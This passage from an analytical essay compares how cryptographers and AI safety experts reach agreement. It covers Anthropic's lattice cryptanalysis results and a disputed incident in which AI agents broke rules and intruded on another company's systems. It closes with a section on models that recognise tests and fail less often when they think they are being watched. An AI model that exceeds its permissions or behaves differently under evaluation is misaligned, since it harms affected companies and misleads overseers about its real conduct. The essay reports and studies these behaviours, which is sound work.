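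Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel described agents as willing to risk their own reward to benefit the group, and compared some of the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. They reply that such text is only a plausible continuation of what the model has seen, not evidence of an intention. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) makes a similar complaint about news coverage, calling "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

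The panel had anticipated part of this. In a note in the brief, which Tucker and colleagues quote, it explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The panel also described liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs. It then listed the difficulties, including proving causation, defining reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to pay.

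This answers the charge that the panel ignored the company, but not the complaint about emphasis. The two explanations are also compatible. As Tucker and colleagues say, liability is a reason to act without waiting for agreement about extinction. But the company may be liable whether the fault was in the training or the test environment, and its engineers need to know which to change to prevent another incident.

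OpenAI could narrow the dispute by repeating the tests in a secure environment, giving the agents a legitimate way to finish each task, and counting how often they still tried to break the rules. The critics' explanation would look stronger if the attempts nearly disappeared, and the panel's concern about training would look stronger if they continued. Outsiders cannot run this experiment without OpenAI's help because they lack the unreleased models and a full description of the original tests.

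### The attack on lattice cryptography

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. Finding the secret is easy with the key but very hard without it. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster but may help an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based two of its standards on structured lattices: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Web browsers and messaging services already use ML-KEM.

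On 30 November Anthropic published results that an internal model had found, including a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its verdict the same day. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. Anthropic had shown the results to several of them on 16 November, so the verdict took two weeks to reach.

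CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the advance is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns how the computation an attack requires grows with the size of the lattice. For a fixed number of components, the computation the new attack requires is roughly n raised to a power proportional to log n, where n measures the size of each component, and this grows much more slowly than an exponential.

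Such a result can matter a great deal in theory and very little in practice. Suppose that the best old attack on an invented scheme takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n).

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹²⁸⁰ steps |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸¹⁹² | 2³⁹²⁰ |

The new attack is better only when n is above about 6,400. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components. CIRG estimated that Anthropic's attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. It would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

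CIRG therefore recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a much smaller quantum computer would break the older systems. It also expected the attack to improve soon. As a precaution, it advised users to choose the highest security level they could support and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. It asked NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they were somewhat less efficient.

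Others soon reached the same main conclusion. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) told existing users to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry was more likely to expose their data than the new attack. Ryan expected the implications to take weeks or months to sort out. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

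This agreement concerned the present, but cryptographers remain divided about how far to trust structured lattices over the coming decades. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had argued in June that no expert would now recommend relying on ideal lattices, a closely related kind, as a foundation for security. Anthropic acknowledged that its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, saw no immediate threat but warned against dismissing the discovery.

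An earlier case shows how quickly cryptographers can change their minds. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for standardisation. HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the public disclosure, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though its designers had known about the attack since June. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to give up a position when the evidence contradicted it, and here they seem to have done so. But HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, so the earlier agreement that it was promising was less reliable than it had seemed.

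### The findings that nobody could check

In the same week, cryptographers faced a second set of findings that they could not examine. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They did not name the systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It was at first unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers.

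On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that these weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

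Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" filled by fears that much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That might be consistent with the joint statement if "enough" means an enormous amount, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

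Some weeks earlier, the NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to unnamed sources cited by The New York Times. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement announced no pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

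Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing such research. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports choosing carefully when to disclose a discovery, so that defenders have time to respond. But she argues that cryptography owes its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that a few laboratories or one country cannot contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest disclosed alongside the article.

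The joint statement gives her argument some support, since two companies found weaknesses separately and a third laboratory might do the same. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have similar models and plenty of computing power, so their success does not show that a less well-equipped rival could soon follow. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China would steal the work. A pause could reduce that danger even if it did nothing to stop independent discovery. Whether a pause would be worthwhile depends on how much sooner defenders would learn what to replace if the research continued, and only people with access to the findings can estimate that.

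CIRG asked AI companies for information that would help with this kind of judgement: what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Suppose an expert thinks a scheme has a 30 per cent chance of having a serious weakness. If a thorough search would find such a weakness 80 per cent of the time, an unsuccessful search should lower that estimate to about 8 per cent. If a quick search would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 28 per cent. When a company reports that it found nothing but doesn't describe its effort, outsiders have very little basis for revising their estimates.

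### Why the cryptographers agreed sooner

| | Lattice papers | Unpublished cryptographic findings | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available to outsiders | Full proofs | None | Company disclosures and a limited outside review |
| Agreed test of the main claim | The cost of breaking a standard at its actual size | The same, but outsiders cannot apply it | None for whether training had produced harmful goals |
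| Body that could give an official answer | NIST | US agencies, using private evidence | None; the UN panel only advises |
| Expert assessment | The day of publication, after two weeks of private access | Agencies' warning on 2 December, months after private talks began | METR's report in August and the UN brief in September |

Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proofs were public and had been checked by computer in Lean. Reviewers could therefore focus on what the theorems meant for real systems instead of hunting for mistakes. Because Lean cannot determine whether a theorem threatens a web browser, CIRG had to estimate the resources the attack would require, partly with the help of AI models.

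Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a break. They specify what an attacker can do and how many operations an attack should require, then check whether a new method needs fewer. NIST sets the standards, so users knew to wait for its decision. AI safety experts have no comparable threshold for misalignment and no body whose ruling both sides would accept.

The unpublished findings help show which of these advantages mattered most. Cryptographers had the same definitions and standards body for both sets of results, but could assess only the set with public proofs. Public evidence was therefore necessary for their agreement, but it would probably not have been enough in the Hugging Face case. Even if OpenAI released every message its agents exchanged, the panel and its critics could still disagree about whether an agent's written reasoning reveals why it acted.

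The difference is partly because the two groups faced different questions. CIRG had to say whether an attack threatens a particular standard today, while the UN panel was also asking what an incident implies about AI systems that do not yet exist. Cryptographers also disagree about questions of that kind, such as whether AI will eventually defeat structured lattices. The panel and its critics are fairly close on the narrower facts of the breach. Both accept that the agents intruded on another company's systems and that poor security was partly to blame.

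### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, unlike a lattice, which has the same properties whether or not anyone is studying it. The UN panel had already noted in its July report that some models can detect when someone is testing them.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions 1 per cent of the time when it classifies a situation as a test and 20 per cent of the time when it does not. If it classifies 95 per cent of test cases as tests, testers will observe a failure rate of about 2 per cent (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20). If it classifies only 10 per cent of cases in ordinary use as tests, its failure rate there will be about 18 per cent. A second model that fails 2 per cent of the time everywhere would get the same test result but fail about one-ninth as often in ordinary use.

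A bad test result can also overstate the danger, because a model that treats the test as a harmless exercise may break rules it would follow in real use. Even when a model's output mentions a possible test, the model may not have concluded that it is being tested, or changed its behaviour as a result.

Testers could count only the cases in which the model expressed no suspicion. In 1,000 trials of the imaginary model, there would be about 50 such cases, including about ten failures. Chance could easily make the number of failures five or 15, so the estimated failure rate might be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. The method also depends on models writing their suspicions down, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in September that agents are becoming harder to monitor.

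Experts can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic or by studying how models behave in ordinary use. The second approach avoids artificial tests, but developers hold most of the records.
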